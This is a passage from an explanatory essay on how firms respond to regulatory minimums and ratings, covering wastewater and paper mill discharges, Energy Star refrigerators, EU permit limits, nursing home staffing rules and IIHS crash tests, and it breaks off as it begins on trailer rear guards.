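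Most large American facilities that discharge wastewater report their pollution levels to the government every month. *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001) analysed eight years of these reports, mainly from sewage works. Permits usually limited oxygen demand to a monthly average of 30 milligrams per litre, but plants often averaged around 6, a fifth of the limit.

Plant managers and regulators say the gap is there to absorb bad months. If so, plants with less predictable discharges should keep a wider margin, as the safety-margin formula implies. Horowitz tested this on 764 plants, leaving out those whose discharges had shifted abruptly, perhaps because of new equipment or new managers. The more variable plants discharged less on average, and the effect was large. At the median plant, the estimated chance of a violation was below 1 percent.

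Random variation explains only part of the margin. Horowitz estimated that plants with perfectly steady results would still discharge only about 60 percent of what their permits allow, or about 18 milligrams per litre under a limit of 30. By that estimate, a plant that discharges 6 milligrams per litre keeps about half of its 24-milligram margin because its results are unpredictable and half for other reasons. The split is rough because no real plant has perfectly steady results.

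Horowitz thought the other reasons were mainly pressure from local communities and perhaps managers' difficulty in judging their own performance from erratic monthly figures. The evidence for community pressure is suggestive at best, because local income and the share of minority residents seemed to have large effects but he could not measure them precisely. Between 10 and 25 percent of the plants were not over-complying at all, and small plants in poorer communities tended to have a higher risk of violations.

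### How mills respond when a neighbour is fined

Paper mills also stay well below their limits. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) cites an earlier finding by McClelland and Horowitz that pulp and paper plants discharged about half the oxygen demand their permits allowed. The paper's own data covered 251 large mills in 28 states for 168 months between 1990 and 2004. These mills discharged less than 40 percent of the permitted oxygen demand and about 30 percent of the permitted suspended solids (small particles floating in the water). In an average month, about 1 percent of mills broke a limit.

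Tougher enforcement might achieve little in such an industry, because a mill at 40 percent of its limit has no violation to correct. Shimshack and Ward tested this by looking at what mills did in the year after their state fined another mill. They compared each mill with itself at other times, allowing for the season, recent inspections and long-term trends.

| | Oxygen demand | Suspended solids |
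| --- | --- | --- |
| Average discharge, as a share of the limit | Under 40% | About 30% |
| Fall in the year after a fine on another mill | About 6% | About 8% |
| Same fall in a simple before-and-after comparison | 5.2% | 9.6% |

Discharges fell across the whole range, including among the cleanest quarter of results, though they fell more towards the dirtier end. Even there, most mills were well within their limits. Nine in ten results for oxygen demand were below about 75 percent of the limit.

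Mills that are usually clean still have good reason to worry about fines. About half of all oxygen-demand violations came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit. Most mills clean their water with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and many treatment basins are outdoors, so a mill can discharge 40 percent of its limit for months and then exceed the limit the next month.

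Shimshack and Ward found that after another mill was fined, mills at greater risk of accidentally breaking the oxygen-demand limit cut their discharges more. The risk of breaking the solids limit made no detectable difference, even to discharges of solids. Solids discharges fell more at mills with a high risk of breaking the oxygen-demand limit, probably because the same treatment removes both pollutants. So some over-compliance with one limit is a by-product of caution about another.

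The study relies on discharges the mills reported themselves, but lying could send an employee to prison, and reported discharges were no different when inspectors took samples. A more serious concern is that states don't issue fines at random. Bad weather could raise discharges across a state and lead to a fine, and discharges would then fall anyway when the weather improved. Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines at random among all the mills and found almost no effect. This makes a statistical fluke less likely but doesn't rule out bad weather in one state. There were also only 39 fines, averaging about $32,700.

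### Equipment that comes in large steps

A mill can't buy exactly as much treatment as its permit requires. If the limit is 30 and the smallest suitable system brings discharges down to 15, the mill may run at 15 simply because it would save little by running the system badly. It may also buy a larger system than it needs because it expects the limit to tighten.

This could explain why average discharges stay low year after year, which Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain. But it can't explain why discharges fall within a year after someone else is fined. McClelland and Horowitz also rejected the idea that further cuts cost mills almost nothing. A plant's equipment probably determines roughly how much it discharges, while managers adjust that amount according to how much they fear a violation.

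Because plants fear violations, a limit of 30 can influence a plant running at 6. Horowitz predicted that pollution would rise substantially if plants could trade permits freely, because they could buy permits to cover a bad month and would no longer need to stay well below the limit. He expected discharges to rise if regulators enforced an annual average and to fall if they enforced daily limits. He also warned that tightening a limit might not reduce discharges by the same amount, since community pressure already keeps some plants cleaner than the law requires.

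These plants don't treat the minimum standard as a target to meet exactly. But much of their over-compliance depends on the standard and its enforcement, so a regulator who concluded from the wide margins that the limit was unnecessary could be badly mistaken.

### Refrigerators on the line

Refrigerators follow a very different pattern. Every model sold in the United States must meet a federal minimum efficiency standard, which caps its annual electricity use. Manufacturers can also earn the voluntary Energy Star label for models that use at least a set percentage less than the cap. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined how close models came to the federal cap and to the Energy Star threshold.

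A refrigerator that uses 15 percent less electricity than the maximum allowed is only slightly harder to build than one that uses 14 percent less, so without a requirement at 15 percent, there should be about as many models of each. A spike at 15 percent in a graph of all models therefore suggests bunching, and the evidence is much stronger if the spike moves when the requirement changes.

Houde plotted full-size refrigerators on sale from 2003, counting each model once regardless of sales. The plot had two spikes, one at the federal minimum and one at the Energy Star level. The same manufacturers appeared in both, since each tended to sell models with and without the label.

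The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs Energy Star, raised the label's requirement twice. The label required a 10 percent saving until January 2004, then 15 percent until April 2008, then 20 percent. For a refrigerator that may legally use 600 kilowatt-hours a year, the label's limit fell from 540 to 510 and then to 480. The EPA usually gave a year's notice, during which manufacturers launched models that met the new level. Soon after the change, they dropped models that had lost the label. Between changes, the share of models that just met the federal minimum tended to fall and the spike at the label's limit grew.

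Few models went further than the label required unless the EPA had announced a stricter level. Houde's work on buyers suggests why. Some buyers compare running costs carefully, others look only for the label, and a large share ignore energy use altogether. Under the 2004 rule, a manufacturer that cuts a model's consumption from 515 to 510 wins the buyers who look only for the label, but a further cut to 490 wins no more of them. If enough buyers rely on the label, it can crowd out the most efficient models.

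Houde used three natural experiments to estimate the label's price premium at 1 to 6 percent. The first was the April 2008 change, when 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models sold by a large retailer lost the label though the refrigerators had not changed. Their prices fell relative to the rising prices of other models, but did not drop suddenly. In the second, some models lost the label in 2010 because a faulty testing procedure had led manufacturers to underestimate their electricity use. The third compared models that differed only in energy consumption. An earlier study by Houde estimated that buyers would pay $16 to $75 for the label, also about 1 to 6 percent of the average price.

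Manufacturers can also get the label for a large refrigerator that uses more electricity than a small unlabelled one. The legal maximum depends on a model's size, the position of its freezer and whether it makes ice, and the Energy Star level follows the same formula. Labelled models were slightly larger on average, and 61 to 71 percent of them had ice makers, compared with 40 percent of unlabelled models. This doesn't prove that manufacturers enlarged refrigerators to get the label. Labelled models were also more likely to have stainless steel finishes, so manufacturers may have put the label on products aimed at richer buyers. On average, labelled models still used less electricity, at 504 to 538 kilowatt-hours a year compared with 615 for unlabelled models.

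### Control over the result

Refrigerator makers differ from paper mills mostly because they have more control over the measured result. A refrigerator's official consumption is one figure for the whole model, measured under test conditions before the model goes on sale. If a prototype comes out at 515 and the label requires 510, engineers can change the design and test it again. A mill gets a new measurement every month and can't take back a bad one, so it needs a safety margin.

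The rewards also differ, because exceeding the label brings no extra sales from buyers who look only for the label, while a mill that goes further below its limit reduces its risk of a fine. Horowitz's 60 percent estimate suggests that even water plants with perfectly steady discharges would not cluster at their limits as refrigerators do.

Bunching is therefore poor evidence of how much a company cares, because a refrigerator maker and a mill that both wanted to meet the legal minimum at the lowest cost would have very different graphs. The spikes also don't show levelling down, because the federal minimum was already in force when Houde's data begin.

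### Holding back before the next requirement

Houde mentions another possible reason why so few refrigerators exceeded the label's requirement. Manufacturers may hold back innovation so that the regulator will choose a less demanding requirement next time, which would be an example of the ratchet effect. Houde cites a 2017 study by Amano of televisions under a rising efficiency standard.

The refrigerator data fit this idea but don't establish it. Manufacturers released models that met the new level within the year's notice, so they could evidently do better than they had been doing. But they would also have waited if they simply saw no profit in exceeding the current requirement and never thought about the next one. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need to compare firms whose products strongly influence the next requirement with firms whose products barely affect it, because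 only the first group would gain much by holding back.

### European permits at the lenient end

In the European Union, the limits themselves bunch together. About 52,000 power stations, factories and large farms need a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive. The limits in a permit must reflect the best available techniques, meaning the most effective methods that are proven and affordable for the industry. EU technical documents usually give the emissions achievable with these techniques as a range, because the same equipment performs differently at different sites. National authorities decide where in the range to set each limit, and they can grant exemptions that allow more pollution.

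Authorities mostly set limits at the highest emissions the range allowed. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) found that between 75 and 85 percent of the limits in a sample of permits from several industries were at the lenient end of the range or looser. A Commission annex gives figures from an earlier study of 117 cement plant permits. The figures for four of the pollutants follow, with ranges in milligrams per cubic metre of gas.

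| Pollutant | Range | Looser than the range | Met only the lenient end | Met the strict end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dust from kilns | 10–20 | 7 | 48 | 19 |
| Nitrogen oxides (preheater kilns) | 200–450 | 50 | 31 | 10 |
| Ammonia | 30–50 | 16 | 42 | 16 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 50–400 | 8 | 62 | 25 |

(The 50 loose limits for nitrogen oxides look worse than they are. All of them met a separate limit for cement plants that burn waste.)

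These figures are the limits authorities set, not what factories emitted. A cement plant with a dust limit of 20 may emit only 8. Even limits at the lenient end can constrain firms, because they assume good equipment. Industrial emissions of sulphur oxides and fine particles in the EU halved between 2010 and 2019, although other policies and changes in industry may account for part of the fall.

National habits seem to matter a great deal, even under the same EU law. Officials in Flanders told the Commission's consultants that they used the lenient end by default. The Netherlands applied the strict end to new installations. For existing ones, it started from a level 30 percent above the strict end, and an operator who wanted a looser limit had to show that the costs would outweigh the benefits.

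In glass manufacturing, most strict ends are 40 to 80 percent below the lenient ones. The choice between them can be expensive. For the largest power plants burning coal and other solid fuels, one estimate put the annual cost at €0.6 billion for the lenient end and €5.7 billion for the strict end. Benefits were about five times the cost at the lenient end and about twice the cost at the strict end. On those rounded figures, the extra €5.1 billion would buy a little over €8 billion in benefits, so the stricter limits would still be worthwhile, but with much less benefit per extra euro.

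The EU changed the rule in *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024). In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council criticised the practice of setting limits at the "laxest end" of the range, partly because, they said, it discourages the best firms from adopting more effective techniques. The preamble cites no evidence for that effect. Authorities should now set the strictest limit that each installation can achieve, taking into account whether cutting one pollutant would increase another. The operator must assess whether it can meet the strict end of the range, and it gets a looser limit only if it demonstrates that the best available techniques would not let it reach that end. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas the FDA's draft guidance on single trials may shift it towards the regulator.

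Industry objected that the strict end is often unrealistic. EURACOAL (2022), which represents coal producers, argued that the figures for it often came from very few plants, sometimes only one, and covered one pollutant at a time. A plant with very low nitrogen oxide emissions might not match the best plants on everything else. If EURACOAL is right about the data, the ratchet effect could also be a problem, because one plant's good result could tighten the limits for every plant in the industry, including itself.

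When the Commission assessed the idea in 2022, it expected most operators to submit evidence against a stricter limit rather than change how they worked. Its illustrative calculation assumed that only about 10 percent of existing installations would reduce their emissions further. Even so, it valued the resulting cut in nitrogen oxides from five industries at between €0.9 billion and €2.8 billion a year.

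Member states had until July 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Commission's *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026), a plan to simplify environmental rules, left that deadline in place in slides from January. The slides also listed the article on setting limits among those that people had proposed to amend further. In September the Commission began infringement proceedings against all member states for failing to report full implementation, according to Eunews' *UE, infrazione a tutti i Paesi UE su emissioni industriali* (2026). They had two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Even after national laws change, many existing factories may wait years for a new limit, since the Commission's cost estimates assume that authorities review a permit about once a decade.

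## Nursing homes before and after staffing minimums

American nursing homes offer a better test of levelling down than pollution records or refrigerator catalogues. States introduced or raised staffing minimums at different times, and inspectors recorded each home's staffing about once a year, so researchers can compare the same home's staffing before and after a rule.

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in homes that a rule affects with the change in similar homes that it doesn't. For example, if staffing rises from 2.3 to 2.7 hours of nursing per resident per day in the affected homes and from 2.6 to 2.7 in the others, the rule's estimated effect is 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3 hours. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so researchers usually check whether staffing in the two groups was changing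 at the same rate beforehand.

### New Mexico and Vermont

New Mexico introduced a minimum of 2.5 nursing hours per resident per day in August 2000, and Vermont introduced a minimum of 3 in December 2001. Neither state had previously set a minimum for total nursing hours, and homes had little warning. Bowblis and Ghattas (2016), in *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing*, followed 104 homes from two and a half years before the rule to four years after it. Based on average staffing before the rule, they classified 42 homes below the new minimum as low-staffed and 41 homes more than 10 percent above it as high-staffed. The other 21, which were no more than 10 percent above the minimum, served as the comparison group because they had no need to change.

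| Change relative to the comparison homes | Low-staffed homes | High-staffed homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total nursing hours per resident per day | +0.31* | −0.30* |
| Hours from licensed nurses | +0.04 | −0.10* |
| Licensed nurses' share of nursing hours | −4.3 points* | +0.5 points |
| Share of nurses hired through outside contractors | −1.1 points | −1.9 points* |
| Residents who developed pressure sores | 0.0 points | −1.0 points |
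| Residents who developed contractures | −2.2 points | −7.7 points* |
| Residents newly put in physical restraints | −3.0 points | −5.0 points* |
| Residents with feeding tubes | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

(An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better. Contractures are muscles and other soft tissues that shorten when nobody stretches a resident's limbs.)

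Staffing at the low-staffed homes rose by about 19 minutes per resident per day, as the law intended. Staffing at the high-staffed homes levelled down, falling by about 18 minutes, but stayed above the minimum. These homes had started about 54 minutes above it, so they lost roughly a third of their margin.

The two groups were almost equal in size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The rule narrowed the spread in staffing, but if each home counts equally, average staffing across all 104 rose by less than a minute relative to the comparison homes.

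Only two measures of residents' health changed significantly, and both improved in the homes that had cut staff. Bowblis and Ghattas did not expect this, and concluded that the rule had little effect on quality beyond staffing. The rule also did not clearly drive homes out of business. Ten of the original 114 homes closed, and closure rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Would the best-staffed homes have slipped anyway?

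Chance could explain some of this fall, as it could in the Beijing experiment on minimum contributions. A New Mexico home that usually provides 2.7 hours would normally be in the comparison group. But if it had a few empty beds before the rule and reported 3 hours, it would have counted as high-staffed. Its later return to 2.7 would look like a cut of 0.3 hours, even if the rule had not affected its staffing.

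The comparison group doesn't solve this problem. It removes changes that affected every home, such as a shortage of nurses, but its homes started near the middle and had less far to drift towards it. Flat staffing in all three groups before the rule doesn't rule out the problem either, because Bowblis and Ghattas sorted homes by their averages over those same years. If a home's staffing was high by chance, it would have been high for most of that period and dropped afterwards.

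Before the rule, the high-staffed homes were about 0.8 hours above the comparison homes. Drift could explain the whole fall only if more than a third of that lead was temporary, which is possible because the homes reported the figures themselves. The fall in contracted nurses is consistent with either drift or deliberate cuts. A home that wants to save money may cut agency nurses first, but a home may also have looked well staffed only because it had temporarily taken on agency nurses.

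In the first of two checks, Bowblis and Ghattas sorted homes by a single early inspection. Much of the drift should then have happened before the rule began, so less of it could be mistaken for a response to the rule. The size of the effects varied, but their direction and statistical significance generally held.

The second check compared the homes with those in Nebraska, Rhode Island, Utah and upstate New York, where the rules hadn't changed. Staffing at high-staffed homes fell by 0.21 hours relative to homes in these states, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The comparison group also included homes of every staffing level. A cleaner test would use only homes in those states that had been equally far above 2.5 or 3 hours.

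The result is decent evidence of levelling down, but 0.30 hours is probably too high an estimate of its size.

### Larger samples, smaller cuts

Sixteen states introduced or raised staffing minimums between 1998 and 2001. *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care* (Park 2007) compared nursing homes in those states with homes in other states, using a total sample of 15,217 homes. Park published the main results with Sally Stearns in 2009. She counted a home as low-staffed if, in any year, its staffing hours were below the next year's minimum.

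| Lasting change after a new minimum | Nursing minutes per resident per day | Residents in restraints | Violations found by inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-staffed, nonprofit | +12.4 | −1.3 points | −14% |
| Low-staffed, for-profit | +2.0 | −0.7 points | −6% |
| High-staffed, nonprofit | −0.4 (not significant) | −2.5 points | −17% |
| High-staffed, for-profit | −2.9 | −1.2 points | −15% |

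Among the high-staffed homes, only the for-profit ones cut staff hours. The cut was less than three minutes a day and was significant only at the 10 percent level. Park suggests that these homes may have treated the minimum as the maximum required. She also notes that a 1998 change in how Medicare paid nursing homes put them under pressure to reduce professional staff.

Park's high-staffed group includes homes just above the threshold, which would make any cuts by the best-staffed homes look smaller. But that can't explain the gap between the two studies, because the average cut would still have been about 12 minutes if Bowblis and Ghattas had merged their high-staffed and comparison homes. Park's method is also less exposed to drift because she sorted homes using all four years of data, not only the years before a rule. Levelling down was therefore probably much smaller nationally than in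 New Mexico and Vermont.

Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied California and Ohio, which had both tightened existing rules. Total nursing hours rose by 5 percent on average. Bowblis and Ghattas report that, in this study too, the best-staffed quarter of homes reduced nurse aide hours while the worst-staffed quarter increased them.

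A good home might cut staffing partly for legal reasons. Federal law requires "sufficient" nursing staff without giving a number, so homes look to what is customary in their area, which is also how courts often judge negligence. Bowblis (2022), in *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation*, argues that a state minimum often becomes that custom. California's code encourages this by requiring homes to employ sufficient staff to provide 3.5 hours. A home that provides 4 hours may then see less risk of a lawsuit in dropping to 3.6. This explanation doesn't depend on the resentment that experimenters found in the laboratory. But Bowblis also writes that staffing at most homes converges to slightly above the minimum, a stronger claim than Park's results support.

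If nursing homes treat minimums as targets, lowering a minimum should reduce staffing. In 2022, Florida cut the required nurse aide hours from 2.5 to 2 per resident per day. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) found that aides' hours fell from 2.55 in April 2021 to 2.33 in October 2022, and total nursing hours fell from 3.93 to 3.60. Emergency visits and hospital stays rose. Aides' hours had been very close to the old minimum, so the rule had probably kept them from falling earlier. However, the pandemic disrupted staffing over the same months, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate its effects from those of the rule change.

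Missouri abolished its staffing ratio in the late 1990s or soon after, and most of the people interviewed for *State Experiences with Minimum Nursing Staff Ratios for Nursing Facilities* (Tilly, Black and colleagues, 2003) thought that neither staffing nor quality had changed. Some said inspectors now found it easier to cite a home for poor staffing, because they could apply the federal "sufficient staff" requirement instead of a ratio that the home might technically meet. These are recollections, though, and people in other states said the opposite about citations.

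### Economising on what the rule doesn't count

A rule that sets a minimum for total nursing hours counts an aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's. Aides need only 75 hours of training and cost much less. In New Mexico, low-staffed homes met the new minimum while slightly reducing registered nurses' hours. Low-staffed homes in Vermont added registered nurses, but added aides faster. Chen and Grabowski likewise found that the share of professional nurses fell in California and Ohio.

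Homes also saved money on staff the minimums didn't count. In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer examined inspections from 1999 to 2004 and found that higher nursing minimums were associated with fewer housekeeping, food service and activities staff. Chen and Grabowski also found cuts in staff who don't provide direct care.

This is designing to the test, and it can happen even if the best homes don't get worse. The low-staffed homes the rule was meant to improve have the strongest reason to do it, because they have to find the money for extra nursing hours.

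A narrower rule may leave less room for substitution. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, a study of homes nationwide from 1996 to 2005, estimated that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour improved the quality of care by 25 percent, mainly because low-quality homes got better. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them. However, even a rule for licensed nurses doesn't cover support staff such as cleaners, and Bowblis and Hyer found that support staffing declined under both kinds of rule.

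### Whether residents benefited

Researchers have studied two increases in California's staffing minimum, and both times staffing rose much more clearly than residents' health improved. A 1999 law raised the minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours, which left nearly three-quarters of homes below it. Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, reasoned that if extra staff improved care, the homes furthest below the new minimum should improve most, since they had to hire the most. Aides' hours rose by 10 percent on average and by up to 30 percent in some homes, but he found no effect on patients' health or overall quality.

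In 2018 California adopted its current minimums for total nursing hours and for aide hours. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California with neighbouring states and found that total nursing hours rose by 4.8 percent. Three of 13 quality measures improved, but only one improvement was significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 13 measures, we would expect one or two to pass the looser 10 percent threshold by chance. About 10 percent of homes still missed the overall minimum in 2019, and about 30 percent missed the minimum for aides.

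Other results are more favourable. Chen and Grabowski found fewer severe violations and improvement in some conditions that need intensive nursing. Park found fewer violations and less use of restraints in every group, but the high-staffed homes, which added no staff, improved at least as much as the low-staffed ones. She suggests that homes may have responded to the standards in other ways, or that states may have launched other quality programmes at the same time. In a separate analysis designed to isolate the effect of staffing, she found that more nursing hours reduced pressure sores, contractures and catheter use.

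So extra nursing can help residents even where a staffing minimum does little for them. The minimum may add too few hours, or the home may add hours from its lowest-paid staff and cut elsewhere. Illinois instead paid homes bonuses for higher staffing, up to $38.68 a day for each resident on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The bonuses depended on staffing adjusted for how much care residents needed. Olenski and colleagues found modest improvements in residents' health, according to HealthDay's *Policy Incentivizing High Staffing of Nursing Homes May Improve Patient Health* (2026).

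### Costs, closures and the federal rule

Staffing minimums raised staffing at nursing homes without causing the closures that owners have long warned about, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The finding comes from a study by Rachel Werner, who directs the institute, and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in March 2026. The study covered nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023, and the half of those states that had no minimum throughout the period served as a comparison group. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, and net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

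Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. Homes may have taken more patients on Medicare, which pays better, or states may have raised their Medicaid rates. If the money came from higher rates, a minimum without extra funding could be worse for homes.

The added hours came from aides and licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. LeadingAge's *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures* notes that the study didn't investigate whether homes had paid for the added hours by cutting housekeeping, kitchen staff or activities. An average gain in staffing also can't show whether the best-staffed homes reduced theirs.

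The federal staffing minimum would have tested this nationally, but the government repealed it before it took effect. Consumer Voice (2026), a patients' group that had worried the minimum might become a ceiling, opposed the repeal. Werner (2026) also opposed it in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care*, noting that two-thirds of homes had been below the rule's requirements in every month of 2023. She projected that meeting them would save about 13,000 lives a year. California's results give some reason to doubt that a mandate would save that many, since homes can meet one with the cheapest hours it allows.

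## Crash ratings compared with legal minimums for vehicles

Carmakers in the United States face two sets of crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the legal minimums, the first of which took effect in 1968, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, runs separate tests and rates each vehicle good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A carmaker may legally sell a vehicle that IIHS rates poor. But IIHS publishes its results and gives Top Safety Pick and Top Safety Pick+ awards to vehicles that do well across its tests.

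Roofs allow a fairly direct comparison between the two. IIHS began testing roof strength in 2009, and for a good rating a roof had to withstand four times the vehicle's weight before it had crushed by five inches. NHTSA raised its own requirement for roofs in the same year, but only to the low end of what IIHS called marginal. By 2022 virtually every vehicle was earning a good rating, according to Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*. Carmakers had evidently not stopped at the legal minimum. (The same paper also describes the federal requirement as similar to what a good rating needed, which is hard to square with this, so the gap may have been modest.)

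Ratings in the side-impact test, which began in 2003, rose just as steeply. Brumbelow, an IIHS researcher, found that 27 percent of models from 2004–06 earned a good rating and 41 percent a poor one. Among models from 2014–17, 93 percent were rated good and 1 percent poor. NHTSA also tightened its side-impact standard over those years, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the ratings.

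### The side that nobody tested

Since 1995 IIHS has run a frontal test in which 40 percent of a vehicle's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. By 2012 nearly all new vehicles did well in it, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good ratings were small overlap crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In these crashes, only the front corner strikes a tree, a pole or another car, and the impact largely misses the vehicle's strong front rails. IIHS therefore added a 25 percent overlap test on the driver's side in 2012. At first about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating, and 40 percent were rated poor.

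By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three kinds of redesign carmakers used: reinforcing the compartment where people sit, adding structures at the fenders to absorb energy, and adding parts that catch the obstacle and push the vehicle sideways.

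IIHS then took seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
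| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

Intrusion is how far a crash pushes the vehicle's structure into the space where people sit. In the passenger-side test, the RAV4's door opened, which could have let a passenger fall out, and the pillar holding the Rogue's door hinges tore off.

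Only one of the seven earned a good rating, but that slightly overstates the structural problem. Three held up about equally well on both sides, and one of them, the Encore, missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four were clearly weaker on the passenger's side. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see a difference between the two sides in only the Rogue and the RAV4. The manufacturers of the Forester and the CX-5 had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side alone.

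Carmakers had reasonable grounds for focusing on the driver's side. Every car on the road has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Vehicles are also slightly asymmetrical to begin with, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side.

A further check suggests that the test influenced which side carmakers strengthened. IIHS ran its older 40 percent overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Right-hand-drive countries have their own organisations that run this test on that side, because the driver sits there, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide needs both sides to be strong. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had not been running it on the passenger's side. The RAV4's passenger side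 was strong in the 40 percent overlap test but weak in the small overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but this is a very clear example of designing to the test.

It was also a fairly benign example, since drivers gained real protection. The passenger-side tests show only that passengers missed out on an improvement, not that they were worse off than in older designs.

### Closing the gap

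IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating passenger-side protection, and began doing so in October 2017. To win the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award, a vehicle needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten earned good ratings, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None was rated marginal or poor for structure, and the main remaining problem was that some airbags didn't protect the passenger's head reliably.

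Midsize cars and small SUVs are not strictly comparable, but in a later round of small SUVs, five of seven earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both the driver and passenger sides.

The gap lasted longer in some models. Subaru's Outback did very well in 2017, but the Subaru Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. A car could also earn a good rating despite a difference between its two sides. The Mazda 6 had nine inches of intrusion on the passenger's side and five on the driver's, but it was rated good overall because its belts and airbags protected the dummies.

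### Whether fewer people died

A carmaker could improve its ratings without saving anyone if the test didn't resemble real crashes closely enough. Teoh and Monfort (2023) checked this for the driver's side in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. They calculated the share of drivers in frontal crashes who were killed, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

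Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable vehicles and 5 percent for marginal ones, though the 5 percent difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the measured benefit therefore came from improving a vehicle from poor to acceptable.

The study measured the 12 percent fall across all frontal crashes because police records don't identify small overlap crashes, the kind that the test imitates. If small overlap crashes caused about a quarter of driver deaths, and the new designs helped only in those crashes, then driver deaths in them fell by nearly half.

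Schumacher and colleagues, who also work at IIHS, estimated how many lives all the ratings had saved. They compared deaths per registered vehicle in good-rated vehicles with deaths in the rest, and then asked how many people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed where it was when each test began. For a given year the formula is

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

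where F is the number of deaths, E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated vehicles, G is the share of vehicles rated good that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people died, good-rated vehicles had a 20 percent lower death rate, and their share had risen from 10 to 90 percent. The formula gives 195 lives saved, because about 1,195 people would have died if the share had stayed at 10 percent.

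| IIHS test | Year it began | Lives saved, 1999–2024 | Lower death rate in good-rated vehicles, with seat belt | Without seat belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 percent overlap | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side impact | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

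The total comes to about 48,000 lives. This probably overstates what the ratings achieved, because the calculation assumes that the share of good vehicles would never have risen without them. Carmakers would surely have improved some designs anyway, and NHTSA has published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s. Schumacher and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of other improvements by studying only vehicles with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year, side airbags and electronic stability control. They did not adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight, although their results are close to those of earlier studies that did. They also left out some lives saved, such as those in vehicles that IIHS never rated.

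Revising the test closed most of the gap in the ratings, but the evidence that it saved many passengers is weak. The death rate for passengers wearing seat belts was only 3 percent lower, which could mean that the redesigns helped passengers less than the crash tests suggest. The small difference could also reflect the few years of data and the shortage of badly rated vehicles to compare with.

Legal minimums have saved far more people than crash ratings have. Schumacher and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that half a century of vehicle safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. NHTSA attributes most of the total to federal standards.

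### Guards on the backs of trailers

The back of a large trailer is often higher than the front of a car, so a car that runs into it can slide underneath. The trailer then crushes the top of the car, and the airbags and seat belts can't protect the people inside. To prevent this, most trailers must have a rear guard, a set of steel bars hanging from the back.

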